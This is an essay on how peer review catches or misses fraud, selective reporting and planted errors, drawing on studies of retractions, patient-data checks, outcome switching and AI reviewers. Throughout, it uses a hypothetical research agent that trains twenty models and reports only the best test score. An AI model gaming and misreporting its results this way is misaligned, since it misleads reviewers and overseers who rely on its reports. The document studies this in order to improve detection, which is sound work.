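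Chopra and colleagues also tested whether people have a good reason to judge null results harshly. In a second experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers rated how precisely each study had measured its effect. They rated the null results as much less precise, even though the standard errors were the same. This looks like a mistake in statistical reasoning rather than a sensible inference about hidden flaws. It resembles the surgeons' lower scores for an identical methods section.

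The effect of a welcome result on ratings seems to vary with the reviewers and the task. The evidence that a welcome result also affects error detection comes mainly from the antibiotic experiment, which was large and randomised but used one paper in one branch of medicine.

### Why gamed results benefit

An agent that games its result by trying many models and reporting the one with the highest test score will usually submit a paper that resembles the positive version of the antibiotic paper. If reviewers of such papers behave as the orthopaedic reviewers did, they will be least observant, or least critical, when they read the papers most likely to have been gamed.

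Extra reviewers would only partly make up for this. Suppose three reviewers independently read a paper containing one error as subtle as those in the antibiotic trial. All three would miss it 57% of the time at the detection rate for the no-difference version, and 77% of the time at the rate for the positive version.

The five planted errors did not cause the positive antibiotic result, but gaming does produce the good result, so an implausibly high score might make reviewers suspicious. The invented agent's score of 73%, against a published best of 71%, probably would not raise suspicion, because a two-point improvement is what a reviewer expects from a successful paper.

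Mahoney suggested asking reviewers to judge a study's relevance and methods before they see its results. This would keep an impressive score from influencing their opinion of the methods, but the reviewers still wouldn't learn about the nineteen models that the hypothetical agent left out.

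## How fabricated papers pass review and who finds them later

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon reported in *Science* that he had sent versions of a fabricated paper to 304 open-access journals and that more than half had accepted it. He had invented the author, the university and the results, and added methodological errors that a competent reviewer should have noticed. The journals charged authors a publication fee, so they stood to earn money from each paper they accepted.

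### A fabricated paper at 304 journals

Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013) gives the results as they stood when *Science* went to press.

| Outcome | Journals |
|---|---|
| Accepted the paper | 157 |
| Rejected it | 98 |
| Still reviewing it | 20 |
| Apparently defunct | 29 |

Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 62% accepted the fabricated paper. Only 36 journals sent back reviewers' comments that identified the scientific flaws, according to infoDOCKET's *Scholarly Publishing* (2013), and editors at 16 of these accepted the paper anyway.

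Many of the rejections don't show that reviewers noticed the flaws either. At most 20 of the 98 rejections followed a reviewer's criticism of the science. In the other 78 or more, an editor may have seen the flaws without mentioning them, or turned the paper down for an unrelated reason such as its topic. *PLOS ONE*, probably the best-known journal in the test, rejected the paper and was the only one to raise possible ethical problems.

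These figures are weak evidence about journals in general. Bohannon took 167 of his targets from a directory of open-access journals and 121 from a list of possible "predatory" publishers, which are suspected of collecting fees without reviewing papers properly. Another 16 appeared on both, so 45% of the sample was already under suspicion. He also sent nothing to subscription journals, as the neurobiologist Björn Brembs pointed out. Harnad (2013), in *The Science "Sting"*, wrote that a proper comparison would need subscription journals, perhaps of similar age and impact, though he expected the open-access journals to do worse even then. *Keep calm and carry on* notes that journals owned by the well-known publishers Sage, Elsevier and Wolters Kluwer also accepted the paper.

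Bohannon's test mainly shows at how many of these journals someone read the paper carefully. The paper's bad science was reason enough to reject it, and a competent fabricator would avoid such flaws, so the test can't show whether a careful reviewer would recognise invented data.

### Insiders and auditors

Evidence on more careful fraud has to come from real cases. In 2011 Diederik Stapel, a respected Dutch social psychologist, was found to have committed fraud on a large scale. Stroebe, Postmes and Spears (2012), in *What Can We Do to Reduce Scientific Misconduct?*, write that they had always assumed peer review or failed replications would expose such fraud. To test this assumption, they looked at how 40 other known frauds were discovered. Official reports rarely gave this information, so they relied on newspapers, which limited them to the more spectacular cases. Hardly any of the frauds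 were discovered during review or because a replication failed.

Whistleblowers were by far the most common people to expose fabrication. They were usually collaborators, often PhD students or postdoctoral researchers. Someone in the laboratory may know that an experiment never took place or that nobody ever saw the questionnaires, whereas a reviewer has only what the authors choose to supply.

Insiders often know about misconduct that never becomes public. *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (Steen, Casadevall and Fang, 2013) cites two surveys. In one, 31% of 163 biostatisticians had been involved in a fraudulent project. In the other, 2,212 scientists described 201 likely instances of misconduct over three years. Reporting misconduct can damage a career, and colleagues may advise against it. In the Stapel case, a professor who had found evidence to support his doubts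 asked a senior colleague in the United States what to do. According to Scientific American's *Reluctance to act on suspicions about fellow scientists*, the colleague told him he need not feel obliged to report it.

Audits were another common way fraud was discovered in the 40 cases. An auditor asks for all the material used in a study, typically reanalyses the data, and can also interview the people who supposedly did the work. Such interviews could have exposed the psychologists Cyril Burt and Karen Ruggiero, whose research assistants appear not to have existed. But institutions mostly order an audit when somebody already suspects fraud, so audits often depend on an insider or a suspicious reader. Stroebe and colleagues recommend random audits for this reason, and they think one would most likely have exposed Stapel.

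A research agent that works alone has no junior colleague who might become uneasy about its work. Somebody has to read its run record instead, which contains much of what such a colleague would know.

### Duplicated images

Image checks are different because the evidence is often in the paper itself. *The Prevalence of Inappropriate Image Duplication in Biomedical Research Publications* (Bik, Casadevall and Fang, 2016) examined 20,621 papers published in 40 journals between 1995 and 2014. All the papers mentioned Western blots, a laboratory technique that shows proteins as dark bands in a photograph. The study looked for images that appeared twice in the same paper but supposedly came from different experiments.

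They found such images in 782 papers, or 3.8%. In 230 of these, the same unaltered picture appeared twice, which can easily happen by accident when someone assembles a figure. In 356, one copy was shifted, rotated or reversed. In the remaining 196, parts of an image had been copied or altered, for example by pasting the same band into two places. The last two kinds are more likely to be deliberate, though the team could not establish what any author intended.

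The checkers found these duplicates by eye, without special software, in the same figures the reviewers had received. Finding duplicates was their only task, whereas a reviewer who spends a few hours on a paper has to judge the whole argument and may glance at a blot only to see whether it supports the text.

Inspecting images before publication seems to help. The *Journal of Cell Biology*, which does this, had duplicates in only 0.3% of its papers, while the share at the other journals ranged up to 12.4%. Inspection may not explain the whole difference, because journals with more citations per paper tended to have fewer duplicates anyway. Bik and colleagues also mention that authors with doctored images may avoid a journal known to look for them.

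Later checks of narrower fields have found higher rates. *High prevalence of articles with image-related problems in animal studies*, a 2025 study of research on a type of brain haemorrhage, found problems in 40% of papers. It cites rates between 6% and just over 25% for other samples, including 19% for preclinical research on depression. Some of these figures include image problems other than duplication, and none measures proven fraud.

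Publishers have begun to screen images with software. *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (2025) describes how the American Society for Microbiology adopted a screening tool for its journals. This is partly a response to organised fraud by paper mills, businesses that sell fake papers. They reuse published images, falsify others and now generate some with AI. Software can compare a figure with a large collection of earlier papers, which no reviewer could do from memory. However, a search for duplicates may miss a newly generated image, because it need not be a copy of anything.

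### Improbable statistics

Statistical checks also start from the published paper. In 2012 the psychologist Uri Simonsohn used statistical methods to find problems in articles by two social psychologists, Dirk Smeesters and Lawrence Sanna. *Why a new case of misconduct in psychology heralds interesting times* (Yong, 2012) reports that a committee at Smeesters's university judged the results of two papers highly unlikely and that Smeesters could not produce the raw data. Smeesters and Sanna both resigned, and Sanna withdrew three articles.

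Simonsohn had the same kind of published numbers as the reviewers, but he also had a method for testing whether honest data would produce such numbers, and he was willing to spend time on it. The committee also had the authority to ask for the raw data. A statistical oddity alone seldom settles whether a paper is fraudulent. Stroebe and colleagues warned that nobody had yet established how well such methods separate fraudulent papers from honest ones.

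The Smeesters case is also relevant to gaming because he probably left out data that did not fit, rather than inventing data. The committee concluded that the findings in three of his articles were probably the result of this kind of data selection. A reader can sometimes detect selection from the results that remain, but this is much harder when a paper reports a single score, as the invented agent's paper does.

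### Failed replications

Replication did very little to expose the cases that Stroebe and colleagues collected, although many scientists expect it to catch what reviewers miss. Repeating an experiment produces new data that the original author did not control, which no reviewer can get from the manuscript.

One explanation is that journals rarely published replications, so few people did them and fewer heard about them. Stroebe and colleagues accept this but doubt that more replications would solve the problem. Studies fail to replicate for many innocent reasons, such as a small difference in procedure, so a failed replication is weak evidence of fraud. A successful one doesn't rule out fraud either, because fraudsters tend to choose plausible hypotheses, some of which are true. Other researchers have obtained results broadly similar to some of Stapel's findings that an investigating committee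 suspected were fraudulent.

Replication was more useful for prompting people to re-examine papers. After other physicists repeatedly failed to reproduce Jan Hendrik Schön's results, his colleagues went back and compared his papers. They found similar performance curves for different devices, which exposed the fraud. Reviewers who saw one manuscript at a time were less likely to make that comparison.

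### Retractions and how long they take

A journal can retract an article that it decides is too unreliable to stand. *Misconduct accounts for the majority of retracted scientific publications* (Fang, Steen and Casadevall, 2012) examined all 2,047 retracted articles listed in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, as of May 2012. Misconduct accounted for 67.4% of the retractions and error for 21.3%. Fraud or suspected fraud was the largest single cause, at 43.4% of retractions, and the rest of the misconduct was duplicate publication and plagiarism.

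Earlier researchers had attributed retractions to error much more often, partly because they trusted the retraction notices. Authors often write the notices for their own articles and have little reason to confess. Fang and colleagues also consulted misconduct investigations and press reports, which changed the apparent cause of 158 retractions. One notice cited flaws in "methodological execution and data analysis", but a Harvard investigation had found many instances of fabrication and falsification.

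In another case, the authors wrote only that follow-up experiments had shown part of a figure to be incorrect. Investigators later found that the first author had knowingly chosen a blot because it showed the desired result. This resembles the agent that reports the best of twenty models, except that here the investigators established intent. A search for duplicated images probably would not catch it, since choosing a convenient image doesn't require copying or altering one.

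Newer studies of particular fields and regions also mostly attribute retractions to misconduct. The first row below comes from a study by Nath and colleagues, which *Plagiarism and unethical practices in literature* summarises. The last two come from *Characteristics of retracted biomedical research papers from Latin American institutions* (2025) and *Retractions in Rheumatology* (2026).

| Retracted articles | Number | Misconduct | Error |
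|---|---|---|---|
| Retracted 1982–2002 | 395 | 27.1% | 61.8% |
| PubMed, up to May 2012 | 2,047 | 67.4% | 21.3% |
| Latin American biomedicine | 181 | 63.0% | 21.5% |
| Rheumatology | 381 | 75.3% | 14.9% |

The share of retractions attributed to fraud depends heavily on definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature* (2012), which covered all academic fields, attributed only 20% of retractions to alleged research misconduct and 43% to a loss of faith in the data or their interpretation. Some of the papers in the second group may well have been fraudulent, even though nobody proved it.

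Faked peer review and fabricated data were among the common kinds of misconduct in the rheumatology papers. An author can fake a review by recommending a reviewer whose email address the author controls. The editor then receives a favourable report, but no independent expert has read the paper.

Retractions have become far more common, partly because of a greater willingness to retract. PubMed's total had risen to 4,160 by May 2016, about twice the 2012 figure. The comparison group in the rheumatology study was 15,308 retracted articles from medicine as a whole, though that number may not be directly comparable with the PubMed totals.

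Fraudulent papers usually remain in the literature for years. Using the same 2,047 articles, Steen and colleagues found that journals took 32.9 months on average to retract a paper after publishing it. The average was 26.0 months for error and 46.8 months for confirmed fraud. Articles by authors with more than five retractions took longer, at 52.4 months on average. The anaesthetist Joachim Boldt and his associates had 69 articles retracted in 2011, on average more than six and a half years after publication.

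Part of this delay comes after someone has become suspicious. Fang and colleagues report that the 285 investigations concluded between 2001 and 2010 by the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees misconduct cases in federally funded research, took an average of 20.5 months. The delay is longer for fraud than for error by almost the same amount. This may be a coincidence, since journals often retract a paper before the investigation ends, but proving fraud clearly takes up a good part of the time.

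Journals seem to retract newer papers faster. They took an average of 49.8 months to retract articles published in 2002 or earlier, and 23.8 months for later ones. But much of this improvement could be an illusion, because the data ended in 2012 and could not include, for example, a 2010 paper exposed in 2015.

### What these counts leave out

Papers that reviewers stop rarely enter any of these counts, so the evidence does not show that reviewers almost never catch fraud. Journals can't retract a paper they never published, and newspapers seldom cover rejected manuscripts. The 40 cases that Stroebe and colleagues examined mostly concern people who had already published, so review had failed in these cases almost by definition.

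The 3.8% of papers with duplicated images shows how little such a figure reveals about the detection rate. Suppose a share b of submitted papers contain duplicates, and reviewers notice and stop a share d of these. Suppose also that journals reject papers for other reasons equally often whether or not they contain duplicates. The share of published papers with duplicates is then

b × (1 − d) / (1 − b × d).

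Very different detection rates can produce the same 3.8%.

| Detection rate | Share of submitted papers with duplicates |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 7.3% |
| 90% | 28% |

The last row may look implausible, but only a count of duplicates in submitted manuscripts could rule it out.

Long runs of fabricated papers are rough evidence that reviewers don't often expose fraud. If each of Boldt's 69 papers had carried an independent 5% chance that a reviewer would expose him, he would have had about a 3% chance of getting through them all. At 10% per paper, his chance would have been below 0.1%. This can't be turned into a detection rate, because Boldt had one of the longest runs among an unknown number of fraudsters. The calculation also leaves out reviewers who had doubts and simply recommended rejection, after which an author can try another journal. Reviewers do occasionally expose fraud,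 and Fang and colleagues mention attentive reviewers, along with whistleblowers, as people who have brought serial fraud to light by good fortune.

The counts also leave out fraud that nobody has found. At least half of the papers with duplicated images had features that suggested deliberate manipulation, which comes to about 1.9% of the papers Bik and colleagues examined. At that time, only 0.017% of the articles in PubMed were listed as retracted for any reason. The two figures cover different kinds of research and different periods, but those differences can't fully explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Even well-documented fraud can escape retraction. The biochemist Mark Spector was shown to have fabricated data, yet several of his articles had still not been retracted in 2012.

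The known cases therefore show how people discover fraud after review has failed, but not how often review fails. They are also biased towards frauds that leave traces. Image checkers find careless copying, and statisticians find improbable numbers. A fabricator who works alone, avoids images and invents realistic data may never appear in a sample of known cases.

### The defence that reviewers assume honesty

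Many scientists would say that peer review was never meant to detect fraud, so reviewers shouldn't be blamed for missing it. Reviewers judge whether a hypothesis follows from theory, whether the design is sound and whether the authors have ruled out other explanations. They assume that the authors did what the paper describes.

The defence is partly right on statistical grounds. Stroebe and colleagues put most estimates of the prevalence of research fraud at 1% to 2%. If the same share of manuscripts were fraudulent, a suspicious reviewer with the 60% detection rate and 10% false-positive rate from the earlier example would be right in only 6% to 11% of accusations. A reviewer who treated every author as a suspect would therefore harm many honest people.

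The argument weakens if misconduct is more common. The 2025 study of brain haemorrhage research cites an estimate that 14% of research articles involve fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. At that rate, about half of the same reviewer's accusations would be correct. The two estimates don't measure the same thing, and nobody knows the true figure, so it is hard to say how much suspicion is reasonable.

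The defence also doesn't excuse everything reviewers miss. In several of the cases Stroebe and colleagues studied, the fraudsters were sloppy and left clear signs that could, and perhaps should, have made reviewers suspicious. The flaws in Bohannon's paper were plain bad science, which reviewers are supposed to catch whether or not they trust the author. Noticing that two pictures are the same doesn't require presuming guilt either, and the *Journal of Cell Biology* could add that check without asking its reviewers to investigate fraud.

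If reviewers assume that the data are real, their approval can't be evidence that the data are real. Readers who treat acceptance as a guarantee of honesty are relying on a check that nobody made. Stroebe and colleagues shared that mistaken confidence before the Stapel case, but they later described as an illusion the belief that science eventually exposes all falsified findings. Some of their peers objected that saying so would damage public trust. Stroebe and colleagues replied that the damage comes from the frauds rather than from studying how they happen.

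Reviewers have less reason to assume honesty when the work comes from a research agent. An agent has no career that a false accusation could ruin, and its operator need not take a request for the logs as an insult. Reviewers also don't have to prove intent, because a score that came from gaming is misleading whether or not the agent meant to deceive. Editors can treat human authors in much the same way, without accusing anyone in particular, by asking everyone who submits a trial for the raw data.

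## Reviewers given raw data or a registered plan to compare with the report

In 2019, the journal *Anaesthesia* began asking authors in seven countries for the raw data of every randomised trial they submitted. One of its editors, John Carlisle, had been checking submitted trials for false data since 2017, usually with only the manuscript, so he could compare what he found with and without the raw data.

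### False data and "zombie" trials

*False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) covers 526 trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. Carlisle received, for 153 of the trials, individual patient data, meaning a spreadsheet with a row for each patient and a column for each measurement.

He judged data false if he found material copied from published work, duplicated values in spreadsheet rows or columns, impossible values or incorrect calculations. He used the label whether or not the authors knew about the problem, so it covers honest mistakes as well as fabrication. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought it contained so much false data that a journal would have retracted the paper had the flaws been found after publication.

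| | With patient data | Manuscript only |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 153 | 373 |
| Judged false | 67 (44%) | 6 (2%) |
| Judged zombies | 40 (26%) | 3 (1%) |

These percentages are not detection rates, because nobody knows how many of the trials really had false data.

### What a summary table hides

A trial report mostly gives averages. A typical paper in Carlisle's sample described its patients with about five variables, each summarised as a mean and a standard deviation for each group. The median spreadsheet of raw data had 4,559 cells.

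In a hypothetical example, a fabricator needs the weights of ten patients but has measured only five. He copies the five weights and changes each copy by two or three kilograms.

| Patient | Weight (kg) | Patient | Weight (kg) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.3 | 6 | 74.3 | +3 |
| 2 | 64.8 | 7 | 61.8 | −3 |
| 3 | 82.1 | 8 | 85.1 | +3 |
| 4 | 58.6 | 9 | 60.6 | +2 |
| 5 | 76.9 | 10 | 73.9 | −3 |

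The paper would report a mean weight of 70.9 kg with a standard deviation of 9.2 kg, and no reviewer would object. But in the spreadsheet, the digits after the decimal point run 3, 8, 1, 6, 9 and then repeat in the same order. If last digits are random, the chance that five of them match the previous five is 1 in 100,000.

Carlisle looked for this sort of pattern by deleting the whole numbers and analysing the decimals. He also coloured repeated values, plotted each column's values in the order the authors supplied them, and recalculated the paper's results.

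Longer spreadsheets need more caution because they are more likely to contain matches by chance. A column of 89 values, the median length in Carlisle's sample, has 3,240 pairs of places where two separate runs of five digits could start, so about 3% of such columns would contain a chance match. In a spreadsheet with dozens of columns, one short match would not be surprising. A checker needs longer runs or matches in several columns at once, and Carlisle used simulations to estimate how often chance would produce the sequences he saw.

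Real cases of false data can be hard to spot even with the spreadsheet. *Anaesthesia* published one trial in March 2019 after Carlisle had edited it through five revisions without seeing its data. He received the spreadsheet that month, with 536 rows and 91 columns, and found several copied segments after sorting the rows by age, height and weight. In another trial, he had the spreadsheet from early on but noticed its repeated sequences only at the fourth revision. That trial's authors said that a medical student, whom they had not credited, had made the data up.

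He did identify three zombies from the manuscript alone. One paper reported 32 rates, such as 26 out of 100 patients, and every numerator was even. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and independent, the chance of this would be about 1 in 4 billion. Another paper gave 23 p-values, 21 of them wrong, and the third contained data and graphs copied from a published paper.

Carlisle ran a more general statistical check on the manuscripts, testing whether the patient groups in each trial were more alike, or more different, at the start than random allocation would plausibly make them. It missed most of the trials he judged false, with unremarkable results for 61 of the 73.

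### How much of the gap selection and judgement explain

*Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us* (Ioannidis, 2020), an editorial published with the study, calls the 153 trials a "biased, select sample". Until March 2019 Carlisle asked for data only when something about a trial made him suspicious, and such trials probably contain more false data. But only 16 of the 153 spreadsheets date from that period, and without them the share judged false is still 43%.

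Selection by country is a more serious possibility. The journal's routine requests went to authors in Egypt, mainland China, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, and false data may be more common in trials from some of these countries. Carlisle's counts by country allow a comparison within this group. Before March 2019, he judged 5 of the 171 manuscripts that came without data to be false (3%). Afterwards, he judged 48 of the 108 that came with data to be false (44%).

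That comparison still leaves out the earlier trials that looked suspicious enough for him to request data. The next table avoids the problem by including every trial from the seven countries, with or without a spreadsheet. (His counts by country differ from his overall totals by a trial or two.)

| Trials from the seven countries | Before March 2019 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 184 | 126 |
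| Came with patient data | 13 | 108 |
| Judged false | 12 (7%) | 50 (40%) |
| Judged zombies | 8 (4%) | 34 (27%) |

The share judged false rose about sixfold when the journal changed its policy. Authors in the same countries are unlikely to have become so much less careful or honest at that moment, so selection can explain only a small part of the gap. Under the old policy, Carlisle followed up his suspicions, which seems to have caught about a sixth of what routine requests caught.

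Carlisle's own judgement is harder to rule out as an explanation. He made every decision alone, knowing who had submitted the trial and whether he had the data, and he writes that the paper's most important problem is that "it records my opinion". He was more willing to call a trial a zombie if its authors had submitted one before. There are also many more chances to find an odd pattern in thousands of cells than in ten averages.

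The 44% is not a rate of fraud, because some of the trials he judged false had only small faults. *Anaesthesia* later published two trials with false data after their authors had corrected what looked like minor, unintentional errors. Another 29 spreadsheets arrived after March 2019 from trials in other countries, and he judged 12 of these false but only one a zombie.

The count of zombies is more robust. At the earlier rate, five or six of the 126 later trials would have been zombies, but Carlisle found 34. Mistaken judgement alone could explain the difference only if he were wrong about roughly 28 of them. Ioannidis points out that nobody measured whether a second assessor would agree with Carlisle, but he also thinks most of the anomalies are very unlikely to be due to chance. A stricter judge might well have put the figure far below 44%, but probably not close to 3%.

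No one has independently checked these verdicts. Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, studied 209 of the later trials but relied on Carlisle's original investigations. All 35 trials that they classed as problematic, their term for zombies, had come with patient data. They also looked for features of the manuscript that would identify such trials and found none that did so reliably. For instance, every problematic trial took place at a single hospital or centre, but so did 97% of the others.

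*Development of the Individual Participant Data (IPD) Integrity Tool* (Hunter, Aberoumand and colleagues, 2023) presents a standard procedure for checking patient data. In a preliminary test, the tool identified all five datasets in which other people had already found problems. This is encouraging, but five datasets are too few to rule out a true detection rate as low as about 48%.

Carlisle also sometimes missed false data until his second or third look at a spreadsheet. Ioannidis suspects that Carlisle caught mainly crude fabrication, such as large blocks of data cut and pasted, and missed more skilful manipulation. The true share of false trials among the 153 could therefore be higher than 44% as well as lower.

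Carlisle's checks averaged about three hours per trial, as long as many reviewers spend on a whole review, and one spreadsheet took him more than 24 hours. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) describes nine months in which *Anaesthesia* requested patient data for the trials it sent out for review, wherever they came from. Few of the manuscripts had offered the data, but authors supplied it for 59 of 68 trials. For six trials, the authors responded to the request by reporting errors they had found in their own manuscript.

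### Switched outcomes and the COBPeer study

Researchers who run a clinical trial are supposed to register it publicly before they enrol patients, and to name the primary outcome, the main result by which they will judge the treatment. Suppose they register pain after 24 hours, find no difference, and then report pain after six hours, where the treatment did better, as the primary outcome. They have switched the outcome, which is a form of post-hoc selection. Every number in the paper may still be correct, as in the agent's best-of-twenty paper.

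In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin and colleagues found that ordinary reviewers' comments on 119 trial manuscripts bore little relation to the actual gaps in reporting. To test a remedy, they recruited 119 early-career researchers, mostly physicians, who had never reviewed a trial. Each took a short online course and then checked one manuscript with a tool called COBPeer. For eight topics, such as randomisation and harms, the tool listed what the paper should contain. For the ninth, the researcher compared the primary outcome in the manuscript with the one in the trial's registration. The whole task was meant to take no more than 30 minutes.

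The verdicts of the study's two experienced assessors served as the correct answers. Sensitivity in the table is the detection rate, and specificity is 100% minus the false-positive rate.

| | Early-career reviewer with COBPeer | Usual review |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete reporting: sensitivity | 86% | 20% |
| Incomplete reporting: specificity | 61% | 77% |
| Switched outcome: sensitivity | 61% | 11% |
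| Switched outcome: specificity | 77% | 98% |

Novices with a tool found far more problems than the journals' own reviewers, even though the journals used an average of 2.5 reviewers per manuscript. The novices also raised more false alarms.

Some of the gain in catching incomplete reporting came from flagging nearly everything. On harms, the novices caught 97% of the inadequate descriptions but also wrongly flagged 92% of the adequate ones, so their flags barely distinguished between the two. They did much better on how the random sequence was produced, catching 76% of the inadequate descriptions and wrongly flagging 15% of the adequate ones.

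The assessors found switched outcomes in 36 of the 119 manuscripts. The novices caught 22 of these and wrongly flagged 19 other manuscripts, so slightly over half of their flags were correct. The usual reviewers caught 4 and wrongly flagged 2. Of the manuscripts the usual reviewers did not flag, 28% had a switched outcome, barely below the 30% for all the manuscripts. The figure was 18% for those the novices did not flag.

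Whether 18 more correct flags justify 17 more false ones depends on how editors respond to them. Rejecting a paper because of a false flag would be unfair to its authors, but an editor can settle most such flags by reading one entry in the registration.

The comparison overstates the tool's benefit, because the novices had a single task, had trained for it and knew they were in a study. The ordinary reviewers could also have looked at the registrations, since trial registries are public, so the study cannot separate the benefit of having the registration from the benefit of being told to look at it.

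### Why reviewers rarely make the comparison

Most reviewers do not check a trial's registration. Mathieu, Chan and Ravaud (2013), in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process*, surveyed 676 people who had recently reviewed a trial, and 34% said they had examined its registration. The others most often cited a missing registration number or a lack of time, and 13 had assumed that the journal had already checked. Nearly nine in ten of those who examined the registration said they reported discrepancies. If this were typical, ordinary reviewers should have caught at least a third of the switched outcomes in the COBPeer study, but they caught only 4 of 36. The survey respondents were probably more diligent than most reviewers, or remembered being more diligent than they were.

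Showing reviewers a trial's registered primary outcome does not seem to be enough to make published outcomes match it. Jones, Adams and colleagues tested this in *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*, with 419 manuscripts at 13 medical journals. In one phase of the study, reviewers received a sheet with the registration dates and the registered primary outcome. Of the papers accepted in that phase, 40% had a primary outcome that matched one registered in advance, compared with 38% of those accepted without the sheet.

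This result is less negative than it looks. Only 117 of the 173 accepted trials had been registered before enrolment began, which reviewers could not change, so even perfect reviewing of these papers could not have raised the share above 68%. The study also measured what the journals published rather than what the reviewers noticed. Still, a large benefit would probably have shown up, and Jones, Adams and colleagues (2022) concluded that journals need other approaches.

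An alternative is to assign the comparison to a dedicated checker. In *Discrepancy review* (2022), a small team did this for 21 manuscripts at two journals. Its first procedure, which compared 18 points, took a median of 105 minutes for a clinical trial, and the checkers often disagreed about whether a discrepancy mattered. A shorter version took 28 minutes. Authors addressed most of the comments they received, but without a control group the team could not tell how much the final papers improved. The registrations were also vaguer than the team had expected, so people can reasonably disagree about whether a paper departs from them.

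Language models may make this comparison easier. *RegCheck* (2026) presents a tool that automates parts of it, on the grounds that reviewers seem to avoid doing it.

### What a second record has to contain

Carlisle and the COBPeer reviewers both found problems by comparing the report with another record of the same study. The rest of the paper is occasionally enough to reveal a missing or altered fact, as it was for the 21 wrong p-values, which could be recalculated from other numbers in the paper. If the altered version is consistent with the rest of the paper, or the omission leaves no visible gap, the reviewer needs a second record. A checklist can remind a reviewer that the paper should name a primary outcome, but it can't show that the outcome was changed.

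A reviewer can check a fact only if the second record includes it. Of the 209 trials that Bramley and colleagues examined, 79% had a properly registered primary outcome, but only 5% had a registered analysis plan. A reviewer could therefore check most of the trials for a switched outcome but hardly any for a switched analysis. Similarly, a registration that named test accuracy as the outcome would not show that the agent had trained twenty models, so a reviewer would need the agent's run record instead.

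The date of the record matters too, because authors can amend a registration after seeing their results. *COMPare*, a project that checked trials published in five of the most prestigious medical journals, therefore looked for a protocol or archived registry entry from before each trial began. In 67 trials, it found 354 planned outcomes that the papers did not report and 357 new ones that the authors had added without saying so, according to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*. All of these papers had been through peer review.

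A spreadsheet of patient data offers less protection in this respect than a dated registration, because the authors prepare it. Ioannidis notes that a shared dataset is a final version, which may have gone through tens of rounds of cleaning and manipulation since data entry. A fabricator who invents each patient carefully enough can send the journal a spreadsheet that matches the paper in every detail. A checker would need a record that the fabricator did not write, such as the hospital's files, to expose the fraud.

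## AI reviewers tested on planted errors

Most AI reviewers receive only the paper, without a spreadsheet or trial registration to help them. Since at least 2023, researchers have tested them much as the *BMJ* tested its reviewers, by planting errors in papers and counting how many each system reports. The best systems in the 2026 benchmarks caught between 64% and 81% of the errors. They did well when a flaw was evident in the text but struggled when the flaw was missing information.

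### GPT-5 in 2025

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used papers accepted that year at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The language models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified each paper's main claims and rewrote passages so that one of the claims no longer held. The benchmark has 713 altered papers, each with one planted error.

Five models then read the papers, and each listed up to ten passages that might contain an error, starting with the most serious. GPT-5 did best. Its full list included the planted error in 39.1% of the papers, and its first three passages included it in 19.2%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst, with the planted error on its full list in 19.8% of the papers. These scores are out of date because later benchmarks tested newer models, but the way the team chose its errors is still instructive.

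To make the errors hard to find, the team first asked the model that had written each error to find it again, and discarded the error if the model succeeded. GPT-5 found 726 of its 1,358 errors (53%), and Gemini found 47% of its own. If the team had kept these errors, GPT-5 would presumably have scored well above 39.1% on the test. The scoring was generous, though, because a model only had to point to the right passage, without explaining what was wrong with it.

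In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) planted 90 errors in copies of five papers that members of the team had helped to write. A checker built on GPT-5 caught 60.0% of the errors, compared with 39.1% for the same model in the test above. The errors ranged from miscalculations and typos in formulas to points that require advanced mathematics. The team had not removed the easy ones, which probably explains much of the difference.

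In their main experiment, the checker looked for objective mistakes in the formulas, calculations, tables and text of 2,500 papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS, ICLR or the journal *TMLR*. One copy of GPT-5 listed possible mistakes, and another tried to remove false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of the papers.

Members of the team then examined 316 of these flags, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263, a precision (share of flags that are correct) of 83.2%. The checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each of the 60 papers, so its precision on other papers may differ.

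Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but the human checkers thought 86 of the 263 might change a result or mislead a reader. The AI checker had also marked 62 of those 86 as potentially serious. In one case, an ICLR paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs, about a hundred times the true figure. The checker had no search tool, so GPT-5 must have learned the real size in training.

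This shows that plenty of checkable mistakes survive peer review, but it doesn't give a detection rate for the human reviewers. They may have noticed some of these mistakes and thought them too small to mention, and any that they reported and the authors corrected aren't in the published version. Bianchi and colleagues also told the checker to ignore choices of experimental design, so the 83.2% doesn't cover complaints about which results the authors chose to report.

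### An AI review for every submission

AAAI, a large conference on artificial intelligence, tried AI reviewing on live submissions for its 2026 meeting. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. The system wrote all of them in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

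The system went through each paper in five stages, one for each aspect of quality. It could search the web for related work and run Python code to check calculations. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

To test this design, the team had a language model plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference. The team compared the full system with a single prompt that asked for a review.

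| Kind of error | Planted | Single prompt | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story (how the paper sets up its problem) | 153 | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 173 | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations (how the authors tested their method) | 159 | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61% | 76% |
| Significance (including how the work relates to earlier research) | 154 | 26% | 45% |
| All | 783 | 43% | 64% |

The stage devoted to significance caught 53% of the errors in its category, but the final reviews included only 45%, so the system left out some errors it had found. Human reviewers may do the same.

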